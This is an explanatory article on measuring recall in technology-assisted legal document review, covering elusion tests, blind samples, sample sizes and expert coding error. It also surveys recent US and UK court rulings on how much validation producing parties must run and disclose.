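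The number of documents coded relevant with each tool provides another check on the 91% recall figure. On request 9, the barristers using the commercial tool coded about 1,080 documents relevant. If that were 91% of the total, the collection would hold about 1,190 relevant documents. Barristers using the other tool coded about 2,400 relevant. They may have been too generous with some of those, but about half of the 2,400 would have to be wrongly coded for the 91% to be right.

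Changing the reader could alter the recall estimate more than any likely sampling error. On request 10, which had no blind sample, the original reviewers' reading of the elusion sample gave 89% recall, and the independent reviewer's gave 15%. If that sample had 2,395 documents, as was typical in the study, the original reviewers judged about 16 relevant and the independent reviewer about 750. On request 6, the two readings gave 98% and 100% recall. Harbison and colleagues attribute these high figures to an ambiguous request, which let the readers justify rejecting almost everything.

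Using an independent reader did not fix the test. Across the six requests in the table, the average elusion estimate was 70% with the original reviewers and 69% with the independent one, compared with 52% or 57% for the blind samples, depending on the paper. An independent reader may be less tempted to make the review look good, but still knows nothing about the documents that reviewers wrongly rejected.

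These results come from people with a stake in them. Grossman and Cormack co-wrote both papers and created the software that outperformed the commercial tool. Forrest advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit when courts demand stricter tests. The exact gaps are also uncertain because the two papers' results differ, and the recall formula printed by O'Halloran and colleagues does not show how they weighted groups of different sizes. The flaw in the elusion formula is arithmetical, though, and does not depend on any of their measurements.

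### How many documents to sample

Ahmadia and colleagues explain that estimating recall with a margin of error of five points takes 385 *responsive* documents, because recall is a share of the responsive documents only. Lawyers often hear only that 385 documents are enough. The smaller the share of responsive documents in the collection, the more documents someone has to read to find 385 of them.

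| Richness | Random documents needed to find about 385 responsive ones | Hours at 60 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,540 | 26 |
| 10% | 3,850 | 64 |
| 2% | 19,250 | 321 |
| 1% | 38,500 | 642 |

The figure of 385 assumes the worst case, a recall near 50%. If recall is about 80%, 246 responsive documents give the same margin, which cuts the reading by about a third. In the opioid study, narrowing the margin around 64% to five points would have taken about 350 responsive documents. To find that many at 7.3% richness, the expert would have needed to read about 4,800 documents instead of 1,000.

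Many teams will have to accept a wide margin of error in their recall estimates. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with 500,000 documents, an estimated 10,000 of them responsive. The team codes 8,500 documents as responsive, then samples 1,500 of the remaining 491,500 and finds 10 responsive ones. That implies about 3,290 missed documents and a recall of 67%, but the 95% interval runs from 41% to 83%.

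Even that interval is too narrow, because the 10,000 is also an estimate from a sample. If the team had found 30 responsive documents in a random sample of 1,500, the collection could plausibly hold anywhere from 7,000 to 14,000. Harbison and colleagues criticise a common shortcut for the same reason. Teams estimate the number of responsive documents before the review and stop once reviewers have coded 70% of that number responsive. In this example they would stop at 7,000, which could be all of the responsive documents or only half.

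The null set may contain responsive documents even if a sample from it has none. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend the Rule of Three: if a random sample of *n* documents contains no responsive ones, there is 95% confidence that their true share is at most about 3/*n*. With 300 documents, the limit is 1%. In a null set of 491,500, that is about 4,900 documents, so recall could be as low as 63% even if all 8,500 accepted documents were responsive. A report of 100% recall based on such a sample should therefore include this limit.

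### One sample of everything

Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a simple random sample of the whole collection for most reviews. In their example, a team uses human reviewers, active learning and generative AI on different parts of a million documents, a quarter of them responsive. Senior lawyers who did not work on the review code 1,600 random documents blind and find 400 responsive. The review had identified 350 of those, so estimated recall is 87.5%, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points.

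This design is easy to explain and accounts for every way a document can be missed. It needs no weights, because every document had the same chance of selection. The sample must also cover the null set. Ahmadia and colleagues' instructions refer in places to "all reviewed documents", which a team using continuous active learning could take to exclude documents nobody opened.

The three-part sample can be more precise for the same amount of reading. In Forrest's five-million-document example, a simple random sample of 3,000 would contain about 363 responsive documents, 135 of which the review had found. Recall would again be 37%, but with a margin of about 5 points instead of 2.6. The team can reduce that margin to about 2.8 points without reading more documents, because it knows how many documents reviewers accepted, rejected and left unread. It can calculate the responsive share of each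 group in the sample and multiply it by the group's true size. The choice between the two designs therefore matters much less than whether the sample includes documents that reviewers rejected.

A team can also draw the sample before the review and use it to decide when to stop. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, analyse the common practice of stopping as soon as the review has found the target share of the sample's responsive documents. This practice tends to end the review too early, because the team keeps checking and accepts the first favourable result. With a 50% target, average recall at the stopping point is about 45% if the sample contains 10 responsive documents and 49.5% if it contains 100.

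To guard against an unlucky sample as well, the team has to go past the target. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%. If its sample contains 100 responsive documents, the review has to reach 87 of them, by standard binomial arithmetic. With 1,000 responsive documents, about 822 are enough, so the review can stop much closer to 80%. Lewis and colleagues found that the larger sample usually reduced the total work, because it saved more reading at the end of the review than the extra sampling added.

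Lewis and colleagues count a document as found once a reviewer has opened it, even if the reviewer then marks it not relevant, so end-to-end recall could be well below the certified figure. A team could avoid this problem by counting a sample document as found only if the reviewer also marked it relevant.

### Comparing a review with full manual review

A recall of, say, 65% is hard to judge on its own, because people who read every document might not have done any better. Cormack and colleagues argue that recall estimates are valid only if they come from independent assessments, and useful only for comparing one method with another. They propose two strategies that build blind assessments into a technology-assisted review, so a team can compare its recall with what an exhaustive manual review would have achieved.

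Suppose a team mixes 2,000 random documents, unmarked, into its reviewers' normal work. An independent expert codes the same documents blind and finds 200 responsive. The technology-assisted review identified 130 of them, a recall of 65%, and the reviewers identified 124 when coding the sample, a recall of 62%. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the team has reason to think that manually reviewing every document would have found few more responsive ones.

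The comparison is also less sensitive to an unusual expert. An expert who read the request very broadly would lower both figures, probably by similar amounts. According to the paper's summary on Grossman's website, the aim is a design in which "either method could fairly win".

This is stricter than the Broiler Chicken order, which Grossman helped shape and which treats 70% to 80% as some evidence of an adequate review. But a classifier can do as well as manual review without either one finding enough. If both found only 40% of the relevant documents, the reviewers may need better instructions, and the requesting party would have good reason to object.

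### When an elusion test is enough

The main argument for the elusion test is that it takes little time. Reading 300 unread documents takes five or six hours at the industry rate, compared with 50 to 60 hours for the 3,000 in the Broiler Chicken protocol. The saving shrinks for larger elusion tests. A sample of 2,395 documents already takes 40 to 48 hours, so with about ten more hours the team could run the Broiler Chicken protocol, which also tests the reviewers' decisions. However, that protocol uses an expert's time and requires the party to hand over details of its mistakes.

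Teams can also use the elusion test more narrowly, to check whether the classifier has left many responsive documents unread and decide whether to continue the review. If 5% of a sample from a large null set is clearly responsive, there is more to find, whatever the quality of the earlier coding. If the share is close to zero, reading further down the ranking will probably add little, but the result does not show whether reviewers recognised the responsive documents they had already seen.

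In an unfiltered review, the elusion test is much closer to complete. Nobody rejects documents the classifier selected, so every missed document is in the null set, and the team only needs to add a sample of the accepted documents to measure precision. In the million-document example from Ahmadia and colleagues, the review labelled 100,000 documents responsive, but only 55,000 of them were, and it missed another 45,000 responsive documents. Without that sample, the elusion formula would count all 100,000 as found and give 69% recall instead of the true 55%.

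A team running a filtered review can make up for most of the elusion test's weakness by also sampling the documents the reviewers rejected. Reading another 500 documents takes eight to ten hours. If the team cannot spare the time, it should report the result as the share of unread documents found responsive, not as the recall of the production.

### What to do when the estimate is low

A low recall estimate is more useful if it shows where the responsive documents were missed. In Forrest's example, reviewers had wrongly rejected about 300,000 responsive documents, and another 80,000 were unread. A team would find one missed document for every 2.5 rejected documents it reread, but only one for every 50 unread documents it read. If better-briefed reviewers reread the rejected documents and recognised 80% of the responsive ones, recall would rise from 37% to about 77%. Reading all four million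 unread documents without error would raise it only to 50%.

Rereading 750,000 documents would still take at least 12,500 hours, so the team should begin with the documents that reviewers rejected but the classifier scored highest, and with any reviewer or subject for which the expert often overturned the coding. If most of the missed documents are in the null set instead, the team can lower the cutoff, add training examples or rewrite the prompt.

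Ahmadia and colleagues advise retesting the affected documents after any remedy. They also suggest recording the first result and the repairs, because a production that failed a test and then improved may be easier to defend than one that nobody tested. They warn against promising a particular recall figure before the review starts, since some collections turn out to be much harder than expected. If further work would cost more than it is worth, the parties can agree to accept a lower figure.

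That decision depends on what the missed documents contain. Under the Gilbert order, the question is their "novelty and materiality", meaning whether they add anything to what the other side already has and whether it matters to the case. The other side receives copies of the missed documents in the sample, so it does not have to take the producing party's word for their importance.

Suppose the expert sorts the 200 wrongly rejected documents in Forrest's sample and finds 150 near-duplicates of documents already in the production, 46 of marginal interest, and 4 that are new and important. Each document in the sample represents 1,500 in the collection, so reviewers probably rejected about 6,000 new and important documents, with a 95% interval of roughly 1,600 to 15,000. If the expert had found none, the Rule of Three would still allow for as many as 4,500, so even that result couldn't rule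 out a few crucial missing documents.

The estimates also assume that the expert coded the sample correctly. In Forrest's example, one unread document mistakenly marked responsive would add 2,000 documents to the estimated total. The expert should look closely at the missed documents before the team spends thousands of hours searching for more like them.

A team can then check what the missed documents have in common. If the pump manufacturer's review has 65% recall but almost all the missed documents are copies of a weekly complaints report it has already produced, further review may add little. If recall is 85% but the missed documents all come from one engineer who warned about the battery, the manufacturer should search that engineer's files again, even though the estimate is above the range in the order.

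## Allowing for mistakes by the expert who checks the sample

An expert who codes a sample can miss responsive documents and can also mark non-responsive ones as responsive. The two errors seldom cancel out in a null set, because nearly every document there is non-responsive and the expert has far more chances to make the second error than the first.

Let *p* be the true share of responsive documents in a group, *s* the share of those that the expert recognises, and *f* the share of the other documents that the expert wrongly marks responsive. The expert will then report this share:

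observed = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose a null set holds 4,000,000 documents, 1% of them responsive. The expert recognises 80% of the responsive documents and wrongly marks 1% of the rest as responsive. If the expert coded the whole null set, they would mark 32,000 of the 40,000 responsive documents and 39,600 of the other 3,960,000. That makes 71,600 apparently missed documents, or 1.79% of the set, and more than half of them are false alarms. A random sample of any size coded by this expert would also give an estimate of 1.79% on average.

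Suppose also that the party produced 200,000 documents without a human filter and that 160,000 of them are responsive. True recall is 160,000 out of the 200,000 responsive documents in the whole collection, or 80%. The table shows the recall that the same expert would estimate at different false-alarm rates.

| Non-responsive documents wrongly marked | Apparent number missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
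| 0% | 32,000 | 80% |
| 0.2% | 39,920 | 76% |
| 0.5% | 51,800 | 71% |
| 1% | 71,600 | 64% |
| 2% | 111,200 | 54% |

If the expert never marks a non-responsive document as responsive, overlooking a fifth of the responsive documents in both the production and the null set doesn't change the recall estimate, because both counts shrink by the same proportion. The estimate is too high if the responsive documents in the null set are harder to recognise. If true recall is 80%, an expert who recognises 90% of the responsive documents in the production but only 60% of those in the null set would estimate recall at 86%.

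### Correcting the estimate

If the team knows *s* and *f*, it can rearrange the formula to recover the true share:

*p* = (observed − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, (0.0179 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.01, which gives the correct 40,000 documents. But a small error in *f* makes the result badly wrong, because the numerator is a small difference between two small numbers.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected number missed |
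|---|---|
| 0.5% | 64,900 |
| 1% | 40,000 |
| 1.5% | 14,800 |
| 2% | −10,800 |

A mistake about *s* matters much less. Assuming 70% or 90% instead of 80% gives 45,800 or 35,500 missed documents.

Sampling error adds to the problem. In a sample of 2,000 documents from this null set, the expert would mark about 36 as relevant. The usual 95% interval for the number of missed documents would be about 50,000 to 99,000, which excludes the true figure. Correcting the interval with the exact value of *f* gives 13,000 to 75,000.

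*Approximate recall confidence intervals* (Webber, 2012) proposed calculating confidence intervals for recall by simulation instead of the normal approximation that TREC had used. The method repeatedly draws plausible numbers of responsive documents for the retrieved and unretrieved groups and calculates recall from each draw. A team could also draw plausible values of *s* and *f* in each round, so that the interval reflects uncertainty about the expert's accuracy. If many rounds give zero or negative numbers of missed documents, the sample cannot separate real misses from the expert's false alarms.

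False alarms also affect the decision to stop a review. Lewis and colleagues distinguish stopping rules that rely on every coding decision from those that rely only on the coding of the sample. Their own rules rely only on the sample, and they leave disagreement between assessors to future work. Suppose a review has to reach 87 of 100 responsive sample documents to certify 80% recall. If 10 of the 100 are false alarms that the classifier ranks near the bottom, the review must reach 87 of the 90 truly responsive documents, or 97%, and reviewers may have to read a huge number of extra documents. Lewis and colleagues warn that a single coding error would have large consequences under an older rule that requires the review to find all 10 documents in a small sample.

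### Measuring the expert's error rates

To estimate *s* and *f*, someone has to code some of the expert's documents again. In *Assessor error in stratified evaluation*, Webber, Oard and colleagues (2010) proposed having an authority recode a sample of the assessors' work, then using the error rates to adjust the results. TREC tried this in its 2010 legal exercise, with senior lawyers as the authority. The organisers stopped showing the lawyers the arguments for each appeal, so that they could not tell appealed documents from the others. 38% of appeals succeeded, less than half the rate of the year before. The measured error rate therefore depended on whether the lawyers saw the arguments, which may have drawn their attention to passages they would otherwise have overlooked, or may have swayed them.

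Double coding takes a lot of reading when *f* is small. If a better judge recodes 300 non-responsive documents and finds three false alarms, the 95% interval for *f* runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, which is far too wide for the correction. Recoding 3,000 documents would take 50 hours at 60 documents an hour. If the judge found 30 false alarms among them, the interval would narrow to about 0.7% to 1.4%, but the corrected number of missed documents would still range from about 18,000 to 56,000.

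Rechecking only the documents the expert marked responsive takes less time than rechecking the whole sample. Suppose the expert coded 500 documents from the production and 2,000 from the null set, and marked 321 and 36 of them responsive. A better judge could reread all 357 in six hours and would reject about one from the production and 20 from the null set. The remaining 320 and 16 scale up to 128,000 responsive documents found and 32,000 missed, so estimated recall returns to 80%. The judge should work blind, with both groups and some of the expert's rejections shuffled together.

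This shortcut still assumes that the expert overlooks the same share of responsive documents in both groups. That assumption is harder to test because the expert has overlooked only about four responsive documents among the 1,964 rejected from the null set. A random sample of 300 rejected documents has about an even chance of containing none of the four.

How the documents are selected matters as much as who judges them. In *Predictive Coding Techniques with Manual Review to Identify Privileged Documents in E-Discovery*, Vinjumur (2018) examined which of the existing privilege codings by junior and senior reviewers could serve as a reference, and concluded that senior reviewers' codings of randomly drawn documents were suitable for evaluation and that the rest could train classifiers. Documents that reach a senior lawyer because someone disputed them are harder than average, so error rates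 measured on them would be too high for the whole sample.

### Why a second expert is not enough

The second coder has to be more accurate than the first. Suppose two equally fallible experts, each with *s* = 80% and *f* = 1%, independently code 10,000 documents, 100 of them responsive. Each marks about 179 as responsive, but they agree on only 65 of these. If the team treats the second expert as correct, the first seems to recognise 65 of 179 responsive documents, or 36%, and to wrongly mark 1.2% of the others. Putting those rates into the correction gives 1.79%, the share that the second expert marked, instead of the true 1%.

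Without a better judge, the team needs a statistical model that allows for errors by both experts. Two experts supply three independent counts: the documents both marked, those only the first marked and those only the second marked. But the model has five unknowns, which are the true share of responsive documents and each expert's two error rates. Adding a third expert gives seven counts and seven unknowns, so the model can be solved if the experts' mistakes are independent. If an ambiguous protocol leads all three to make the same mistake, the model will count that mistake as correct.

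A simpler way to use three experts is to let them vote. If their mistakes were independent, the majority would recognise about 90% of the responsive documents and wrongly mark only 0.03% of the others as responsive, and the null set would appear to hold about 37,000 responsive documents. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) describes a smaller gain, from about 65% recall and precision for a single expert measured against another to perhaps 75% for a majority of three.

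Having the same expert code some documents twice gives a minimum for that expert's error rate. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, found that TREC assessors contradicted themselves about 15% of the time. If each document had a right answer, one of every two contradictory answers must be wrong, so at least about 7.5% of those codings were mistaken. This check would not catch a mistake the expert made both times.

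The correction formula also assumes that each document has a right answer. For arguable documents, *p* can only mean the share that a chosen authority would call responsive.

### Comparing two reviews against one imperfect expert

An imperfect expert can still show which of two reviews found more. Let *w* be the share of the expert's responsive codings that are correct, *r* the review's true recall and *a* the share of the expert's false alarms that the review also accepted. If the expert's misses are unrelated to the review's, then:

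estimated recall = *w* × *r* + (1 − *w*) × *a*

Suppose *w* is 90%, Review A has a true recall of 90%, Review B has 80%, and each accepts 2% of the false alarms. The recall estimates are then about 81% and 72%. Both are too low, but they rank the reviews correctly, and the gap between them is about 9 points instead of the true 10.

Now suppose the expert wrote the prompt for Review B, so it repeats the expert's misreadings and marks 90% of the expert's false alarms as responsive. Its estimated recall rises to 81%, the same as Review A's, although it still misses twice as many responsive documents as Review A. A reference can therefore bias the comparison towards one review without anyone intending it.

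Research on search engines supports the same conclusion. *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence* (2025) notes that other researchers have replicated Voorhees's finding that rankings of search systems stay mostly the same when the assessor changes. But *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation* (Carterette and Soboroff, 2010) found that large, systematic assessor errors could greatly change the rankings even though average scores stayed stable.

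The ranking of methods can also be checked with other assessors. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection*, re-examined a TREC comparison in which a fully automatic method scored 0.71 and two semi-automatic methods scored 0.67 and 0.51, measured at the point where recall equals precision. They found no evidence that chance, selection bias or conflicting assessments could account for the ranking. The top-scoring method was the track's baseline, which came from Cormack and Grossman's own software, so they had an interest in that result.

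The reviews being compared must also involve the same task. Grossman and Cormack require the same request, collection and independent assessments. A recall of 80% in one lawsuit and 70% in another is weak evidence of which team did better, and so is comparing a tool's raw selections with documents that people have confirmed.

To compare two reviews directly, Grossman and Cormack recommend sampling 600 documents from each of four groups, which are the documents accepted by both reviews, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. An expert codes all 2,400 blind. Suppose the groups hold 60,000, 15,000, 5,000 and 20,000 responsive documents, respectively. The first review then has 75% recall and the second 65%. If the expert's false positives raise the estimate for the last group to 50,000, the recall estimates fall to 58% and 50%, but the first review still found 15% more responsive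 documents than the second. Errors in the last group change both recall estimates by the same proportion, so the ratio between them avoids the largest source of expert error.

### What 70% recall means

The same reasoning explains why a recall of about 70% can reflect good work. Grossman and Cormack imagine two equally competent teams that each review every document. On their reading of the research, each team will confirm no more than about 70% of what the other marks responsive, so either team would score about 70% recall when measured against the other.

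The formula gives the same result. If only 70% of the documents that an expert marks responsive really are, a flawless review will reject the other 30% and score 70% recall. Many pairs of reviewers score lower than that when measured against each other. The overlap between the two Verizon teams, for example, corresponds to only about 44% recall and precision.

A team can score higher if it learns how the expert reads the request. In TREC's 2009 legal exercise, teams could consult the senior lawyer who set the standard, and the best teams scored above 80% on a combined measure of recall and precision. Their high scores may come partly from sharing the lawyer's interpretation rather than from searching better.

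A score of 70% can equally come from poor work, particularly if the reference is not independent. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a party that takes a complete set of reference codings and changes 30% of the responsive ones to non-responsive. The result has 70% recall when measured against the original set, but at most 49% (70% × 70%) when measured against an independent expert who confirms only 70% of the original.

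Grossman and Cormack also estimate that perhaps 70% or more of the responsive documents in a typical matter resemble one another and may be only marginally important, so a review could reach 70% recall by finding only those.

For these reasons they reject 70% as a pass mark and criticise both sides for using it as one. Requesting parties may demand a score that even careful reviewers cannot reach, while producing parties may use that score to excuse an incomplete search. In 2021 they added that a team cannot tell from recall whether further review would find enough to justify the cost.

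They suggest also running keyword searches on the rejected and unread documents for the kinds of evidence that would matter most, much as an auditor picks out suspicious transactions. The pump manufacturer could search for the engineer's name together with "overheat" or "recall notice". If only 20 such documents exist among four million, a random sample of 2,000 has about a 1% chance of including any of them.

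## What courts make the parties test and disclose

The other side may never see a recall estimate, even a careful one. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure require a reasonable search but do not mention recall, elusion or blind samples, so judges have had to decide how much a party must test and how much of that testing it must disclose. Their rulings differ.

### A reasonable search by a method the party chooses

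Under Rule 26(g), whoever signs a discovery response certifies that they made a "reasonable inquiry" first. A judge must penalise a certification that breaks the rule without substantial justification. The rule has never required a lawyer to read every document. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that when most of the documents get no human review for responsiveness, the reasonable inquiry consists of designing the prompt, sampling the results and keeping records.

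In *Report and Recommendation*, Francis (2021) applied this duty to technology-assisted review (TAR). Francis, a retired judge, was the special master in an antitrust case about chemicals used to make polyurethane. He reasoned that a lawyer might trust a properly instructed employee to search a paper file, but that a party using software to search hundreds of thousands of documents must validate its search.

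The producing party chooses its own search method. In 2016, for example, a New York judge refused to make the city use TAR when it preferred keywords. Lawyers often cite the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, whose Principle 6 holds that the responding party is best placed to choose how to search its own data. Francis stressed that the choice must still be reasonable. A party may use search terms, but not terms that exclude large numbers of relevant documents.

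Judges are also reluctant to allow *discovery on discovery*, in which a party demands information about how its opponent searched rather than about the facts of the case. Under *Taylor v. Google*, a 2024 ruling in the Northern District of California, the requesting party must show a specific deficiency rather than speculate. ComplexDiscovery notes that this favours the producing party, which holds the documents needed to measure elusion. The requesting party must identify a gap in the production before it can see the figures most likely to reveal such gaps.

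Proportionality limits testing as well as searching. Reviewing a blind sample of 3,000 documents is a small expense in a collection of ten million, but in a collection of 5,000 it would take 60% of the time needed to read everything.

English courts put more weight on early discussion. Under Practice Direction 57AD, which governs disclosure in the Business and Property Courts, lawyers should cooperate over technology and should explain a decision not to use TAR, particularly if there are more than 50,000 documents to review. The Competition Appeal Tribunal, which has its own rules, declined in December 2025 to require or forbid AI review in *Gormsen v. Meta*. According to ComplexDiscovery, the tribunal accepted AI as a supplement to human review under rigorous checks, but doubted that language models could handle a case that complex.

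### Whether the test must count reviewers' mistakes

In the polyurethane case, the defendants had collected more than 10 million documents. They planned to narrow these with search terms, review the remaining documents with continuous active learning, and run an elusion test on what reviewers had not read. The plaintiffs wanted an expert to code 5,000 documents blind, including some that reviewers had rejected and some that the search terms had excluded.

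Francis recommended rejecting both plans. The defendants' test ignored responsive documents that the search terms had missed. If the search terms and the later review each had 70% recall, a party would have found only 49% of the responsive documents but would report 70%. The defendants had also not checked the documents their search terms excluded. They wanted "in person" to count only in documents that named a competitor, which would exclude an email about meeting "Joe" in person.

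But Francis also thought the plaintiffs went too far by including reviewers' mistakes in the recall estimate. He wrote that courts had generally not required this, perhaps because it was too late to correct the mistakes by the time anyone calculated recall. Responsible parties instead check reviewers' work throughout the review. Francis suggested allowing for human error by raising the acceptable recall figure, for example from 70% to 72% or 75%.

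Checking during the review is good advice, but the proposed adjustment is too small unless the reviewers are known to be accurate. In the opioid study, the elusion test gave a recall of 100%, while the expert's blind sample gave 64%. It is not necessarily too late to correct mistakes at that stage, because a team can still reread the documents most likely to have been miscoded.

### Two orders for wider testing

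In lawsuits by passengers who alleged sexual assault, Uber planned to use continuous active learning. The two sides could not agree on a protocol for electronic documents, so the court chose between their drafts clause by clause. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024) gave the plaintiffs most of the testing they wanted:

- Uber had to keep reviewing until at least two consecutive batches, totalling 1,000 documents or more, were no more than 10% responsive.
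- The plaintiffs' reviewers could then code the unprivileged documents in the validation sample themselves, without seeing Uber's coding.
- The parties had to record their disagreements in a dispute log, try to settle them and take the rest to the court.
- The parties had to work out a way to measure end-to-end recall, including losses from search terms and human review.

The court based these terms on Uber's duty under Rule 26(g). It also accepted some of Uber's arguments. It allowed search terms before TAR and dropped the plaintiffs' detailed training procedure, because continuous active learning does not need one. The court kept the plaintiffs' proposal that recall below 80% should trigger talks about further searching, but added that even recall below 70% would not necessarily make the review inadequate.

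Letting the other side recode the sample addresses a weakness of most validation tests, in which the producing party's own expert decides which documents the review missed. However, the plaintiffs' reviewers benefit from reading the requests broadly, so their coding is no more neutral than Uber's. The dispute log narrows the dispute to specific documents, which a judge can read.

The March 2024 order does not show that the court rejected an Uber proposal to test only the null set, although Douglas Forrest, the plaintiffs' expert, wrote in his ACEDS article that it had. Uber had already promised in its draft to provide results for documents coded relevant, documents coded not relevant and unreviewed documents. Forrest's footnote gives the docket number of a different case, about insulin prices, and a date seven weeks after the order, so he may have meant a later ruling.

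The insulin case is a clearer example of a judge refusing a narrow test. Express Scripts, a prescription-drug benefits manager, proposed a TAR process that the plaintiffs considered inadequate. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* describes the April 2025 order by Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh. Express Scripts wanted to validate the review with an "elusion set" that excluded documents already put through quality control. Such documents are seldom typical of the rest, so leaving them out could bias the estimate in either direction.

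Singh ordered a sample drawn from all documents subject to TAR, using the Broiler Chicken method. In the order, as ACEDS quotes it, Singh was reluctant to impose a requesting party's preferred tests. But Express Scripts had to show its own test was reasonable, and Singh found that the test risked "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations".

Singh sided with Express Scripts on several other points. She set no stopping point in advance, accepted a commitment to aim for at least 70% recall, and thought it too early to make the company reveal which group each sampled document came from. She also required Express Scripts to train the classifier on every reviewer's decisions for most of the review. If it later wanted to train only on codings that had passed quality control, it had to notify the plaintiffs and, if they objected, wait for a ruling. Singh had considered an opinion from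 Grossman that warned against "cherry-picking" training examples.

### LinkedIn keeps its error rates

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust suit by LinkedIn Premium subscribers, LinkedIn disclosed in May 2026 its 25 search strings and its plan to run aiR on the documents those strings found. When the plaintiffs asked for more detail, LinkedIn said that it had used no training set, that aiR would make the final responsiveness decisions and that people would check samples from each category of results. The review covered 204,444 documents.

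The plaintiffs asked the court to ban the search strings, to make LinkedIn run aiR on all the files of 19 custodians, and to order disclosure of the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking the results. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests on 30 June.

Beeler refused to ban the search strings because the plaintiffs had not shown that any were deficient. Running aiR without them would have meant processing several terabytes, since two custodians alone had about 800 gigabytes. But she ordered the parties to discuss the strings within 21 days. According to ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026), she refused to order disclosure of the test results because the parties' existing order required them only to disclose that they were using TAR, and she treated aiR as "a form of Technology Assisted Review". The plaintiffs' only evidence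 of a deficiency was the number of documents in the review. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) reports that Beeler found this number alone did not justify the request.

Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI making final responsiveness determinations. Andrew Peck, now at the law firm DLA Piper, was the first judge to approve TAR, in 2012. But he notes that the plaintiffs never challenged aiR's role, so Beeler did not have to decide whether a language model should make the final determinations or whether aiR had labelled the documents correctly.

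Law firms that defend companies welcomed the ruling. Holland & Knight (2026) called it a "resounding win for the defense", while Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) stressed that courts will not dictate how a party uses the technology without a specific showing of deficiency. Both readings are fair, but the order does not bind other judges, and it applied a protocol that required very little disclosure. Forrest, who favours wider testing, has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in both the Uber passenger and insulin cases.

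### A narrower ruling than its name suggests

John Bates, a federal judge in Washington, made two rulings in the summer of 2026 that seem to conflict. The plaintiffs had accused companies that distribute class-action settlements of taking kickbacks. On 10 July Bates required validation and allowed technology-assisted review only under a protocol agreed in advance. eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs on Most Disputed Items* quotes his warning that without validation "discovery would be a black box". On 19 August he refused the plaintiffs' request for "three-strata validation".

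The requested "three-strata validation" shared two of its three groups with the Broiler Chicken protocol. Berman's *A Request for "Three-Strata Validation" Was Denied* makes clear that the third group consisted of documents excluded before the review began, not documents that a classifier had left unread.

| Documents to sample | Bates's ruling |
|---|---|
| Coded non-responsive | The parties had already agreed to test these |
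| Coded responsive | No test, because it cannot reveal missing documents and the rules do not forbid overproduction |
| Excluded before the review began | No second test, because the parties had already agreed to sample these before the review |

The ruling therefore did not stop the parties from testing documents that reviewers had rejected. An ordinary elusion test misses these because it samples only unread documents. Berman says the request about excluded documents came too late, but the passages he quotes suggest that the plaintiffs asked in advance for a second test at the end of the review, and that Bates considered that test a duplicate.

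Skipping the check of accepted documents inflates the recall estimate, although Bates was right that this check cannot uncover a missing document. In the opioid sample, testing only the rejected and unread documents would give a recall of 120 out of 146, or 82%, instead of 64%. A party that skips the check should report how many documents it probably missed and what they contain, and not claim a precise recall.

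### Seeing how reviewers trained the software

In one case, the Federal Trade Commission accused Uber of enrolling customers in a paid subscription without their consent. The agency suspected that Uber's reviewers were reading its document requests too narrowly and so training the classifier to exclude relevant documents. Uber had produced about 18,000 documents and described its production as 25% complete, which implied a total of about 72,000. The agency called that total "shockingly low". Uber replied that the 25% figure excluded Slack messages and that the total would be closer to 156,000.

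eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* reports the ruling by Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson on 2 July 2026. Hixson refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85%, because the production was due in 11 days. But he ordered Uber to hand over 300 random, unprivileged documents from the initial training set that reviewers had coded non-responsive. If the agency found that reviewers had trained the classifier improperly, the court could order Uber to retrain it.

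Reviewers had coded about 10% of the documents as responsive. Uber attributed the low rate to broad search terms, while the agency attributed it to overly strict reviewers. Hixson concluded that nobody could tell who was right without data. Uber objected that its choice of training documents was *work product*, the protected material that lawyers prepare for a case. Hixson replied that, by the same logic, the documents coded responsive would also be protected, so a party could refuse to produce anything. He also relied on a 2017 New York case in which the judge had ordered a similar sample of 300 documents.

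A sample of 300 can reveal a serious problem. Suppose reviewers accepted 100 of every 1,000 training documents, and 15 of the 300 sampled rejections, or 5%, turn out to be responsive. The reviewers would then have wrongly rejected about 45 of the other 900 and recognised at most 100 of 145 responsive documents, or 69%. The 95% interval for that figure runs from about 58% to 80%. But the agency could be wrong about which documents are responsive, and if Uber disagreed, the parties would still need a judge to decide how to read the request.

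### Why judges reached different answers

The wording of the protocol, the evidence of a problem and the timing explain most of the differences.

| Case | What was already settled | Timing | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber passengers, 2024 | Little, as the parties had competing drafts | Before the protocol was final | Plaintiffs may recode the sample blind |
| Insulin, 2025 | Express Scripts would aim for at least 70% recall | Before TAR began | Sample from all documents subject to TAR |
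| LinkedIn, June 2026 | A party must disclose its use of TAR | After LinkedIn had disclosed its method | No disclosure of error rates |
| FTC and Uber, July 2026 | A 75% recall target | 11 days before the deadline | Sample of 300 rejected training documents, same recall target |
| Settlement companies, August 2026 | Tests of excluded and rejected documents | While the parties were settling validation terms | No additional tests |

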